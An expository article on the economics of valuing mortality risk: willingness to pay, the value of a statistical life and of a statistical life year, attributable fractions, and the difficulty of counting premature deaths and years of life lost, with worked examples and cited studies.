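# What willingness-to-pay totals for preventable deaths say about welfare

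## What willingness to pay for a lower risk of death measures

Dirty air, unsafe roads and vaccine-preventable infections kill people who might otherwise have lived. Economists put a money value on that loss by comparing the actual world with a counterfactual, the world as it would have been without a given cause of death. They price the difference by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Governments use the same prices in benefit-cost analysis, which compares the money value of a policy's benefits with its costs. Lower mortality risk accounts for most of the benefits of health and safety rules, according to *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, an explainer from the US research institute Resources for the Future.

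A person's willingness to pay (WTP) for a change is the most money he or she would give up to get it. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people, and each person's WTP for it is $1,000. The risk reductions add up to one expected death averted, which economists also call one statistical life saved, and the group would pay up to $10 million for it. Dividing one person's $1,000 by the 1 in 10,000 reduction gives the same $10 million. This ratio is the value per statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of dying, expressed per expected death.

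"Expected" here means "on average", as in probability theory. If an average of 30 of the 10,000 people would have died this year without the programme, an average of 29 will die with it, though the actual count could be 25 or 34 in either case. No one in the group has $10 million to hand over or faces a choice in which that sum would save a life. The US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation* reaches the same $10 million using 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. The agency adds that this is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death, but people have long disputed whether the word "statistical" can really separate the two.

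Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least money a person would take to put up with a harm or go without a benefit. If a new factory would raise everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, for example, each person's WTA is the least he or she would take to put up with that added risk. A person's means limit willingness to pay but set no such limit on WTA.

### The trade between money and survival

The standard model of this trade covers a single period. Drèze published it in French in 1962, where few English-speaking economists noticed it, and Jones-Lee worked with it again in 1974. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, set it out as follows. A person has wealth w and survives the period with probability p. Wealth brings the person utility u(w) if alive and v(w) if dead, the second being, for instance, the satisfaction of leaving the money to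 one's children. Expected utility is then

V = p·u(w) + (1 − p)·v(w)

Hammitt and Treich assume that life is better than death at any level of wealth (u > v), that an extra dollar is worth more to the living than to the dead and never does harm (u′ > v′ ≥ 0), and that extra dollars do not become more valuable as wealth grows (u″ ≤ 0 and v″ ≤ 0).

Now raise the probability of survival by a tiny amount dp, and take away just enough wealth to leave expected utility where it was. The gain from better odds and the loss from less money must cancel:

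[u(w) − v(w)]·dp + [p·u′(w) + (1 − p)·v′(w)]·dw = 0

Rearranging gives the VSL:

VSL = −dw/dp = [u(w) − v(w)] / [p·u′(w) + (1 − p)·v′(w)]

Willingness to pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, per unit of risk, is the steepness of a curve on a graph with survival probability on the horizontal axis and wealth on the vertical axis. The curve joins all the combinations a person likes equally well. Its steepness equals the difference in utility between being alive and being dead, divided by the expected utility of one more dollar, given the person's chance of being alive to spend it. The division converts utility into dollars.

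A person's VSL is therefore not fixed. It rises with wealth, because richer people have more to lose by dying and lose no more utility, and usually less, from spending a dollar. It also rises with the risk of death, because someone who will probably not live to spend the money gives up little by parting with it. Pratt and Zeckhauser named this the "dead-anyway effect". And since the VSL is the slope at one point on a curve, it gives the value of small changes from that point and can be badly wrong for large ones.

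*Life and Death Choices*, a chapter of the textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory*, puts numbers into a version of this model. Utility is the square root of consumption for the living, and the same square root minus a constant K for the dead. An extra dollar therefore counts equally in both states, which departs from the assumptions above but makes the algebra easy. The VSL is then 2K times the square root of consumption. With consumption of $25,000 and K at 3,162, it is about $1 million, which was the right order of magnitude for American estimates in the late twentieth century. Researchers can't observe K and can only infer it from how people trade money for risk, so the model helps to interpret a measured VSL but cannot supply one.

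### Compensating and equivalent variation

Willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) can each be either a compensating or an equivalent variation. A compensating variation is the amount a person would have to pay or receive along with a change to be as well off as before it. An equivalent variation is the amount they would have to pay or receive instead of the change to be as well off as the change would have made them.

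| | Compensating variation | Equivalent variation |
|---|---|---|
| Project that lowers risk | WTP to have it | WTA to go without it |
| Project that raises risk | WTA to put up with it | WTP to prevent it |

For a project that raises survival probability by x, the compensating variation is the payment P that solves

(p + x)·u(w − P) + (1 − p − x)·v(w − P) = p·u(w) + (1 − p)·v(w)

and the equivalent variation is the receipt C that solves

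p·u(w + C) + (1 − p)·v(w + C) = (p + x)·u(w) + (1 − p − x)·v(w)

For the textbook's consumer and a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000, P is $99.89 and C is $100.09. The VSL multiplied by the risk change is $100. The 20-cent difference between P and C is negligible, so for risks of this size an analyst can use the VSL without specifying which variation it represents.

For larger changes, the choice between compensating and equivalent variation matters, and it is partly a moral choice. The compensating variation is the most people would pay to move from the world as it is to the better one. The equivalent variation is the amount they would need to receive, if the world stayed as it is, to be as well off as they would have been in the better one. An economist who values a world without some class of preventable deaths has to choose one of these measures, whether or not they report the choice with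 the published figure.

Benefit-cost analysis also uses compensating variations to judge whether a policy passes the compensation test, or Kaldor–Hicks test. A policy passes if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not anyone pays the compensation.

Suppose the programme for the 10,000 costs $6 million. Each person could pay $600, which is $400 less than the programme is worth to them, and this would cover the cost and leave everyone better off. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* gives this possibility as the formal justification for benefit-cost analysis, but says that charging each beneficiary this way is probably impractical. If people who breathe different air pay the $6 million instead, the programme still passes the benefit-cost test, but those people are worse off. EPA therefore says that the test leaves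 out how benefits and costs are distributed, and that policymakers will typically need other information as well. *How to value a person’s life* describes the tradition as making a stronger claim, that a change is good if and only if the compensating variations sum to more than zero. This goes well beyond saying that the winners could compensate the losers, and it needs a separate argument.

### Where the numbers come from

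Most of the older evidence comes from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more, the workers who take it are accepting extra pay at a rate of $10 million per expected death. Researchers look for this premium across many occupations and try to hold everything else about the job and the worker constant. The premium is a sum that workers accept for bearing risk, but agencies use it as a sum that people would pay to avoid risk. This substitution is justified, at least in the model, because the difference between the two sums is small.

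Wage studies have the advantage of using real payments. But they work only if workers know the risks and are free to change jobs. *The Value of Human Life* (Linnerooth 1979) identifies these two assumptions as the method's most critical weakness. Wage studies also leave out people without jobs, including most people over 65. Resources for the Future stresses this gap because EPA's rules appear to matter greatly for the health of that age group. Researchers have looked for similar trade-offs between money and risk in what people pay for cars and for houses near highways or toxic-waste sites, but other features of a house also affect its price, and their effects are hard to separate from the effect of risk.

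Surveys can reach anybody. The researcher describes a small risk, explains how large it is, and asks what the respondent would pay to reduce it. Respondents don't actually pay, however, and people are poor at thinking about tiny probabilities. Hammitt and Treich note that stated WTP tends to be insensitive to the size of the risk change, which is a problem because the VSL is WTP divided by that change. If respondents offer $1,000 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000 and the same $1,000 for 2 in 10,000, the VSL is $10 million on one questionnaire and $5 million on the other.

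US agencies nevertheless use similar figures. For 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services uses a central VSL of $14.1 million, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million, all in 2025 dollars. According to Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026), these values are based on a 2016 literature review's range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars. The department updates that range for inflation and income growth, assuming that the VSL rises in proportion to income. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2025 is $14.2 million, given in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Agencies under both parties have valued mortality risk this way for decades, although The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) warns of a recent break with that consensus.

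The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the agencies draw on much the same kinds of American study, and the high estimate at Health and Human Services is more than three times the low one. There is little direct evidence for poorer countries. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, a project led by the World Health Organization, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) scale the US figure to each country's income per head. Their global average for 2024 is 3.76 million international dollars, a unit that adjusts for differences in price levels.

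### From lost earnings to willingness to pay

Until the late 1960s, economists usually valued a death by the lost-earnings method, or human-capital approach. This method sets the value of a life at the person's expected future earnings, discounted to the present, and in some versions subtracts what the person would have consumed. Anglo-American courts used similar reasoning to decide what a dead person's dependants could recover. The method needs little more than a table of wages, which helps to explain why Linnerooth still found it popular in 1979. Its results are hard to defend because it gives no value to years after retirement or to unpaid work at home, and in the version that subtracts consumption, the death of a pensioner who lives on savings counts as a gain. It also takes no account of how much the person wanted to go on living.

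Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces the replacement to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers and recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. They had given no weight to the crews' lives. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were livid, and RAND's economists spent much of the following decade debating whether an analysis could measure lives and dollars on the same scale.

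In a 1963 dissertation under the economist Thomas Schelling, the former fighter pilot Jack Carlson inferred the value of a pilot's life from what the Air Force was prepared to spend. An ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber, initially estimated to cost $80 million, implied a value of at least $1.17 million to $9 million per life. Carlson also found that pilots accepted an extra risk of death of roughly 2 to 5 in 1,000 a year for $2,280 in hazard pay. Dividing the pay by the risk would have given between $491,000 and $983,000 per life, but Carlson did not do the division. Banzhaf's explanation is that the Air Force, choosing for a whole group, thought in terms of lives, while a pilot choosing a job considered only a risk, and nobody had yet connected the two.

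Schelling connected them in the 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. The essay sets aside the worth of a human life and asks what it is worth to reduce the statistical probability of death. Worth to whom? Schelling's answer was "to the people who may die", so that the value of a public programme depends on the private trades of those it protects, which an economist can look for in prices or ask about in surveys. Schelling saw no reason why a person's future earnings should bear any particular relation to that value. (Two of the models that Linnerooth reviewed do derive such a relation, from an assumption about lifetime utility that Linnerooth considered unrealistic.)

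Ezra Mishan tied the idea to welfare economics in 1971. He argued that economists who compare policies by whether the gainers could compensate the losers need to know what each person would pay for the reduction in risk, which is usually small. They cannot infer this from lost earnings, because a retired person with no earnings to lose may still pay a good deal to stay alive.

Banzhaf points out a drawback of Schelling's move to valuing risk reduction. Such values can be measured, but they are relevant to a different policy question from the value of the lives a policy will save. The VSL has features of both, because analysts measure it on risks and report it per life.

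### From a price on small risks to a welfare total

Getting from a VSL to a claim about how much better off people would be without some class of deaths takes five steps.

1. **Choose a counterfactual.** A world "without deaths from air pollution" might have perfectly clean air, or air as clean as the cleanest country's, or the air that a particular law would bring about. Each gives a different total.
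2. **Count the deaths.** The analyst estimates how many fewer people would die in that world, and has to decide whether a death put off by a month counts the same as one put off by forty years.
3. **Price the risk change.** This means picking a VSL, and with it a group of workers or survey respondents whose choices will stand in for everyone else's.
4. **Scale it up.** The $1,000 in the worked case bought a reduction of 1 in 10,000. Removing a major cause of death can change a person's risk by far more than that, and multiplying the VSL by the number of deaths assumes that the rate of exchange holds all the way.
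5. **Add across people.** The total treats a dollar of one person's willingness to pay as equal to a dollar of anyone else's, however rich or poor the two may be.

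## Counting the deaths that would not have happened

Registrars can record only the deaths that happen, so researchers have to estimate how many would have happened in a healthier world. The estimate depends on which healthier world they choose. Some imagine a world without an exposure such as polluted air, some imagine one without a cause of death such as lung cancer, and some imagine one where death rates match the lowest that any country has reached.

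### Three counterfactuals

In a city with polluted air, 1,000 people might die each year, 60 of them from lung cancer. If the air had been clean, some of those 60 would not have developed the disease, and some people who died of heart attacks would have lived longer. Lung cancers caused by smoking alone would have happened anyway. A regulator who wants to know what cleaner air would do needs this counterfactual, which removes an exposure. It requires estimating how much the pollution raises the risk of death and deciding how clean the air would be.

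Estimating the value of a cure for lung cancer instead requires a counterfactual that removes lung cancer as a cause of death, whatever brought it on, and leaves the air as dirty as it was. Deaths in the city that year would fall by less than 60, because some of the 60 people would have died of something else before the year ended.

Counting excess deaths in a pandemic also requires an estimate of how many people would have died without it. According to *Excess Deaths in the United States During the First Year of COVID-19*, making this estimate is the most important difficulty. The analysis uses records of all US deaths from March 2009 onwards. A different method of projecting deaths from the years before the pandemic would give a different number of excess deaths, even though the same number of people died.

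The remaining approach compares death rates with a benchmark, without considering exposures or diseases. Frontier mortality is the lowest death rate, or nearly the lowest, achieved anywhere for a given age group, and avoidable mortality is the gap between a population's own rate and that benchmark. If 30 of every 1,000 people in the city aged 70 to 74 die each year, and the frontier rate is 12 per 1,000, 18 of the deaths count as avoidable. An estimate of 40 million avoidable deaths worldwide uses a frontier of this kind. The gap shows how far a population is from the best results so far, but not what would close it or whether any policy could. The lowest rate for infants may also come from one country and the lowest rate for people in their seventies from another, in which case no country has achieved the lowest rate at every age.

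Researchers don't agree on the age below which a death counts as premature, and Mazzuco et al. (2021) warn that premature mortality is hard to measure unambiguously. Norheim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Halving premature death and improving quality of life at all ages*, use 70, and draw on the large variation in premature death rates to assess whether the world could halve them by 2050. The National Academies' *Measuring the Risks and Causes of Premature Death* (2015) mentions cut-offs of 75 and 80, as well as a reference age of 86 in the Global Burden of Disease, an international project that estimates how much death and illness each disease and risk factor causes. That age was the highest average lifespan in any country of more than 5 million people. A death at 78 is therefore premature if the threshold is 80 or 86, but not if it is 70 or 75.

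The benchmark can also come from within the same country. *The cost of child health inequalities in Aotearoa New Zealand* compares the ages at which Māori children died with the life expectancy of non-Māori of the same sex, and finds that avoidable deaths cause the loss of 5,210 life years annually. The study converts this into 66.8 "statistical lives", or one for every 78 years. The statistical life used in the VSL is a different unit because it does not depend on how many years each person stands to gain.

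People still die in all of these counterfactuals, only later. Suppose a country has a million births and a million deaths a year, a life expectancy of 80 and a stable population of 80 million. Cleaner air then raises life expectancy to 81. Deaths fall below a million a year for a while and the population grows to 81 million, but annual deaths return to a million as the people who gained time grow old. The shortfall totals a million deaths and happens only once. *The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved* criticises the common assumption that removing an exposure permanently cuts annual deaths by the number attributed to it, and recommends estimating the effect on life expectancy instead, which it considers simpler and of more interest for public health.

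### The attributable fraction

When researchers remove an exposure, they usually begin with the relative risk, R, which is the death rate among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people without the exposure. If R is 1.25, exposed people have 125 deaths for every 100 they would have at the lower rate. The extra 25 are 20% of the 125. In general the attributable fraction is

(R − 1) / R

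and 0.25 divided by 1.25 is 0.20. Multiplying the fraction by the number of deaths among exposed people gives the attributable deaths. If only half of a population's deaths occur among exposed people, the fraction for the whole population is half as large, or 10%. Our World in Data describes this population-wide version as a popular measure of how many people die from a risk factor.

*Wood heater smoke and mortality in the Australian Capital Territory* shows how to convert a relative risk into a sum of money. The territory averaged 2,160 deaths a year from 2017 to 2019. The researchers subtract 10% for accidents, suicides and deaths in early childhood, which leaves 1,944. They take a published figure for how much mortality rises with each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, scale it to the amount that wood heaters add, and apply the formula. They then multiply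 the attributable deaths by Australia's recommended VSL of $5.3 million. For illustration, if 10 micrograms raised mortality by 8% and heaters added 1 microgram, the relative risk would be 1.08 to the power of one tenth, or about 1.0077. The attributable fraction would be 0.77%, giving about 15 deaths a year and a cost of about $79 million.

If the relative risk is right, the calculation supports the claim that the death rate would be lower by that fraction in the first year of clean air. Readers, and often researchers, mistakenly take it to mean that the exposure killed 15 particular people and had no effect on when the other 1,929 died.

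### Excess cases and early cases

In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins (1988) explain why those two claims differ. They follow a group of exposed people for a fixed period and sort those who fall ill into three groups. Without the exposure, the first group would have fallen ill at the same time, the second would have fallen ill later in the period, and the third would not have fallen ill during the period at all. The excess fraction includes only the third group. The etiologic fraction (from "etiology", the study of causes) also includes the second, since the exposure helped to cause their illness too.

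Their example is a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, none in the first five years and six in the last five. Perhaps the radiation made every case appear five years early. Without it, the last six cases would have appeared after the 20 years ended, and the other 18 would have appeared later but still within the period. The excess fraction is then 6/24, but the etiologic fraction is 24/24, because the radiation harmed everyone who fell ill. Or perhaps the radiation caused mutations in six soldiers and did not affect the others, in which case both fractions are 6/24. A perfect comparison group of unexposed soldiers would have 18 cases either way, so deciding between the two accounts requires knowing how radiation causes leukaemia, and neither a larger sample nor better statistics would be enough.

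The difference can decide a court case. Greenland and Robins discuss proposed legislation that would fully compensate plaintiffs only if the probability that the exposure induced their disease was above 50%. Based on these 24 cases, the probability for each soldier is either 25% or 100%.

When the outcome is death, the excess fraction also depends on how long the researcher follows people. Greenland and Robins give the example of people born in the United States in 1860 who developed rabies, which was always fatal before modern life support. Rabies caused all their deaths, but they would all have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so the excess fraction over that period is zero.

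The usual formula, (R − 1)/R, can give the wrong answer even when the relative risk, R, stays constant. Greenland and Robins imagine an exposure that cuts everyone's life in half, in a population whose death rate does not change with age. The death rate doubles, so the formula gives 50%, although the exposure shortened every life. If the researcher stops counting deaths after a period equal to the average unexposed lifetime, the excess fraction is 27%.

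The etiologic fraction also does not measure how early people die. Tay-Sachs disease kills in early childhood, while people with the gene for Huntington's disease usually live well into adulthood, yet the etiologic fraction for death is close to one for both. Greenland and Robins therefore suggest measuring years of life lost where timing matters, though they do not think this measure is always best. If dormitories kept homeless people from freezing to death, some of those people might soon die of the effects of alcoholism, and the gain in years would be small. Greenland and Robins think a large etiologic fraction for homelessness would still be a matter of social concern.

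### Why the number of early deaths stays unknown

Hammitt, Morfeld, Tuomisto and Erren (2020), in *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost*, apply this reasoning to estimates of deaths from air pollution and other environmental hazards. They conclude that mortality data alone, even from a randomized trial, cannot show how many deaths an exposure brought forward.

Suppose five people would have died at 76, 77, 78, 79 and 80 without the exposure, but with it the deaths occur at 75, 76, 77, 78 and 79. Each person may have died one year early, or the person who would have died at 80 may have died at 75 while the other four were unaffected. The group loses five life years in either case, but the number of early deaths is five in the first and one in the second. A randomized trial would produce the same two lists of ages in both cases, because it compares groups, and nobody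 can observe the same person's death both with and without the exposure.

Hammitt and colleagues also calculate that, if the exposure does cause deaths, the share of all deaths it brings forward can range from 1/e (about 37%) of the attributable fraction to 100%. With a relative risk of 1.25 and 1,000 deaths, the formula gives 200 attributable deaths, but anywhere from 74 to 1,000 people could have died early.

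The upper limit is reached if everybody dies a little early. The lower limit comes from comparing how many people are still alive at each age with and without the exposure. If the exposure multiplies the death rate by 1.25 at every age, the gap is widest at the age when 41% of unexposed people and 33% of exposed people are alive. About 8% of the exposed group must therefore have died before that age when they would otherwise have lived past it, and it is possible that nobody else lost any time. The minimum for a relative risk of 1.25 is thus about 82 deaths in 1,000. The 37% figure is the limit that the minimum approaches as the relative risk gets closer to 1, where most estimates for air pollution lie.

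The total number of years lost is on firmer ground. Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, proves that researchers can estimate it without bias if the exposed and unexposed groups are truly comparable and the exposure never delays a death. The standard method finds the excess deaths at each age, which are the observed deaths minus the number expected at unexposed death rates. It then multiplies them by the average time that unexposed people who outlive that age have left. Applied to the five people, it gives these results:

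| Age at death | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Excess deaths | Years left | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 76 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 77 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 78 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 79 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5 | 2.72 | 2.28 | | 5 |

The total of five lost years is correct, but 2.28 excess deaths is the wrong number of early deaths. The true number is five if everybody lost one year, or one if the person who died at 75 lost all five. The breakdown by age is also wrong, because the method assigns three lost years to that person, who lost either one or five.

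Morfeld shows the same problem on a larger scale with a hypothetical group of 100,000 men. An exposure shortens their lives by a total of 255,094 years. The death records would be the same whether each affected man lost five years or some lost five and others ten. In this example, the standard method overstates the years lost by men who died before about 65 and understates the years lost by older men. Any claim that the lost years fall mostly on people who die young, or mostly on people who die old, therefore depends on an assumption about how the exposure kills.

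*Be careful when estimating years of life lost* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, prints Morfeld's much stronger charge that most mainstream work on the global burden of disease is scientifically unjustified because it divides up lost years by age and disease. Gelman replies briefly that life years adjusted for health are still a good unit, and that the fault lies with appealing but problematic ways of estimating them. Morfeld's proof supports the complaint about the breakdowns, but it also shows that an all-cause total can be sound, so the charge is too broad if it covers every result that these projects publish. In a report from IOM, Britain's Institute of Occupational Medicine, specialists had already listed as open the underlying question of how much earlier people die, on average, if air pollution advances their deaths.

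### Competing causes of death

A person can die only once, so a researcher who estimates the effect of eliminating one cause of death has to decide when the people spared would have died of something else. The simplest assumption is that they would face the same risks as other people of their age. But many people who die of lung cancer have smoked for decades, and smoking also damages the heart. Without the cancer, they might still have died earlier than other people of their age, from a heart attack. Researchers cannot check this from death certificates, because nobody observes the death that the cancer prevented.

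Morfeld illustrates the problem with a pair of perfectly matched twins. Suppose the exposed twin dies of lung cancer at 68 and the unexposed twin dies of a heart attack at 74. The exposure shortened the first twin's life by six years. It brought death from lung cancer forward by at least six years, since the unexposed twin reached 74 without dying of it, but the exact figure can't be known because the heart attack came first.

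Estimates for a single disease can therefore be wrong even when the all-cause total is right. Suppose a smoker exposed to asbestos dies of lung cancer at 60, and a matched smoker without asbestos exposure dies of a heart attack at 64. A non-smoker exposed to asbestos dies of lung cancer at 66, and a matched non-smoker without exposure dies of lung cancer at 74. Asbestos shortened one life by four years and the other by eight. Both people it harmed died of lung cancer, so the total should be 12 years whether the estimate covers all causes or only lung cancer. The standard method gives 12 years for all causes but 17 for lung cancer alone, because only the all-cause calculation subtracts a share of the heart attack death at 64 as one expected without asbestos.

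Causes can also work together, so adding up the deaths preventable by removing each risk factor can give more deaths than occurred. Some people develop lung cancer only because they both smoked and breathed asbestos. If ten people died this way, removing the cigarettes would have prevented all ten deaths, and so would removing the asbestos. A researcher who attributes ten deaths to each exposure and adds them gets 20. Greenland and Robins note that, among people exposed to both asbestos and smoking, the attributable fractions for the two sum to more than one.

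### Pricing a risk without knowing who died early

Hammitt and colleagues argue that removing an exposure can still be valued. They hold that the value of a change in a population's risk does not depend on how many deaths the exposure brought forward, as long as nobody can tell whose risk changes more and whose changes less.

While all five people are still alive, none of them knows who will die first. With the exposure, each has a one in five chance of dying at each age from 75 to 79. Without it, those ages become 76 to 80. These chances are the same whether the exposure takes one year from everybody or five years from one person. What people will pay to remove the exposure depends on their chances and their wealth, so each person's payment, and the total, would be the same in both cases. An economist needs to know the average change in the death rate at each age, which the data do provide.

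Hammitt argues in *Premature deaths, statistical lives, and the economic value of mortality risk* that it is misleading to present the economic value as a number of lives saved multiplied by a VSL, because the value is the sum of what many people would pay for small reductions in their risk at each age. *Developing and testing an environmental economics approach*, which puts a value on the health effects of urban environments, similarly defines its attributed deaths as the sum of many small risks rather than as individual people.

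The defence works only for someone who judges a policy by people's prospects before they know what will happen to them. Someone who thinks it is worse for one person to lose five years than for five people to lose one year each would want to know how the lost years were distributed, and nobody can learn that from a mortality study.

The argument fails even for economists who value prospects once it is possible to tell whose risk will change more. Suppose cleaner air will avert one expected death among 10,000 people. Half of them would pay for safety at a rate of $14 million per expected death averted, and half at a rate of $6 million. If everyone's risk falls by 1 in 10,000, the payments add up to $10 million. If a medical test shows that the whole benefit will go to the half with the higher rate, whose risk falls by 2 in 10,000, the total is $14 million. If it will all go to the other half,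 the total is $6 million. The average fall in risk and the number of expected deaths averted are the same in all three cases. People may also change what they are willing to pay once they learn which group they are in.

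## Choosing between deaths, life years and life expectancy

To value an estimated fall in death rates, an economist can price either the deaths prevented or the time gained. At a VSL of $10 million, a programme that cuts everyone's risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1,000 to each person, whatever their age. Pricing the time gained requires a value per statistical life year (VSLY), which is the money value of one expected year of life. Economists usually get it by dividing a VSL by the number of years that the people studied have left. If they have 40 years left, the VSLY is $250,000. A person with 40 years left gains 0.004 of a year from the programme, which is still worth $1,000. A person with 10 years left gains 0.001 of a year, which is worth $250.

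If the programme covers 10,000 people of each kind, it averts two expected deaths. The total is $20 million at the VSL and $12.5 million at the VSLY, although both totals use the same counterfactual and death rates.

The gap can be wider in practice, because the average person in a VSL study is about 40 and many causes of death mostly kill much older people. *Two numbers, one decision*, from the British health-economics research group OHE, cites an estimate that deaths from London's summer heat-island effect cost £987 million using a VSL and £453 million using a VSLY.

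The choice can also change whether a policy appears to be worth its cost. *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve* found that social distancing in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic was worth its cost only if the average VSL of the people it saved was at least $5.85 million. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a review for governments, reports that Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren later applied three pricing rules to the ages of Americans who died of COVID-19. A single VSL for all ages gave $10.63 million per death and a VSL that peaks in middle age gave $8.31 million, both above the break-even point, while a constant VSLY gave $4.47 million, which is below it.

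### Discounting and health

Many economists discount future life years, so that a year of life decades away counts for less than a year now. Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, give the formula for a person with L years left and a discount rate of r:

VSLY = r·VSL / [1 − (1 + r)^(−L)]

At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years count as about 23, so a VSL of $10 million gives a VSLY of about $433,000. Ten years count as about 8.5, which raises the benefit for the person with 10 years left from $250 to $369. Discounting therefore narrows the gap between old and young. Someone who borrows a published VSLY that was calculated this way could overstate benefits by multiplying it by undiscounted years. With the $433,000 figure, the younger person's benefit would come out at about $1,730 instead of $1,000.

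Health economists often also weight life years by health, using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY and a year in poor health as a fraction of one. The philosopher John Broome uses a similar unit, the healthy life year, to compare people's wellbeing. Dividing a VSL by the number of QALYs a person can expect gives a value per QALY.

Pega and colleagues warn that all such conversions depend on restrictive assumptions that may not hold. For example, a constant value per QALY implies that people would pay twice as much for twice the gain, but surveys suggest they pay less per QALY as the gain grows.

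### Hammitt's consistent values

Hammitt (2023), in *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk using Values per Life*, shows that the three units need not conflict. Suppose a person's risk of dying at age t falls briefly, which reduces the expected number of deaths by ΔL. Someone who survives at that age can expect to live another LE(t) years, or QALE(t) years after adjusting for health. The risk reduction therefore adds ΔL × LE(t) expected life years and ΔL × QALE(t) expected QALYs. If v is the most the person would pay for it, then

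VSL(t) = v / ΔL

VSLY(t) = v / [ΔL × LE(t)] = VSL(t) / LE(t)

value per QALY(t) = v / [ΔL × QALE(t)] = VSL(t) / QALE(t)

Multiplying each value by its own quantity gives v again, so an analyst who knows how the values change with age will reach the same total using deaths, life years or life expectancy.

Problems arise when the analyst assumes that a value is the same at every age. Life expectancy falls as people get older, so if the VSL is constant, the VSLY must rise with age, and if the VSLY is constant, the VSL must fall. Average health also declines with age, so QALE(t) falls faster than LE(t), and the VSLY and the value per QALY cannot both be constant. At most one of the three values can be constant, and Hammitt thinks that probably none is.

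Hammitt's illustrations use death rates for American women, whose remaining life expectancy is 81 years at birth, 42.5 at age 40 and 9.65 at age 80. If the VSL is $10 million at every age, the VSLY is $123,000 at birth, $235,000 at 40 and $1,036,000 at 80. If the VSLY is instead $235,000 at every age, the VSL falls from $19.1 million at birth to $2.3 million at 80.

For a risk reduction that lasts, Hammitt adds up the value of the reduction at each age:

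V = ∫ VSL(t)·r(t)·s(t)·δ(t) dt

Here r(t) is the reduction in the risk of dying at age t, s(t) is the chance of being alive at that age, and δ(t) is the discount factor. The integral starts at the age when the risk reduction begins. Replacing VSL(t) with VSLY(t) × LE(t) leaves V unchanged, but replacing VSL(t) with a constant can change V greatly.

The table shows what three kinds of risk reduction are worth to one woman, without discounting. The first lowers her risk of death by 5 in 100,000 for one year. The second lowers her risk by a small fixed amount each year for the rest of her life, as safer roads might. The third lowers it by a small fixed percentage each year, as a treatment for heart disease might. Hammitt sizes the reductions so that each is worth $500 to a 40-year-old at a constant VSL.

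| Risk reduction | Value held constant | From birth | From age 40 | From age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | VSL | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| One year | VSLY | $953 | $500 | $113 |
| One year | Value per QALY | $988 | $500 | $106 |
| Same amount every year | VSL | $953 | $500 | $113 |
| Same amount every year | VSLY | $931 | $266 | $17 |
| Same amount every year | Value per QALY | $940 | $261 | $16 |
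| Same percentage every year | VSL | $498 | $500 | $491 |
| Same percentage every year | VSLY | $120 | $110 | $59 |
| Same percentage every year | Value per QALY | $116 | $106 | $55 |

Reducing the risk of death by the same percentage at every age is the most relevant case for estimates of what pollution costs, because a relative risk that is constant across ages describes this kind of change. Most of the deaths it averts are in old age, when each adds few years of life. The reduction is therefore worth four to eight times as much under a constant value of a statistical life (VSL) as under a constant value of a statistical life year (VSLY), depending on the starting age. Discounting at 3% lowers the ratio to between two and five.

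Part of the difference comes from what the units count. When an analyst multiplies a VSL by "lives saved", the count includes every expected death averted at each age but does not subtract the same people's later deaths. Life years account for those later deaths. They also don't require knowing how many people died early, which analysts cannot determine from mortality data.

### What people of different ages will pay

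Economic theory does not imply that WTP rises in proportion to the years a person has left, the relationship that would justify a constant VSLY. An older person has fewer years to gain by surviving, but may have more savings and has less time to spend them. Hammitt shows with a two-period model that a longer life expectancy can raise or lower the VSL. People with longer to live gain more by surviving, but their money has to last longer, so they give up more by spending a dollar on safety.

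In American wage data, the VSL rises and then falls with age. Kniesner and Viscusi put it at $6.1 million for workers aged 18, $14.3 million at 46 and $9.4 million at 62, in 2022 dollars. The VSLY from the same data also varies with age. It peaks at $686,000 at 54 and is higher at 62 than at 39. These estimates are strong evidence against a constant VSLY during working life, but they stop at 62, and many of the deaths that analysts want to value occur at older ages.

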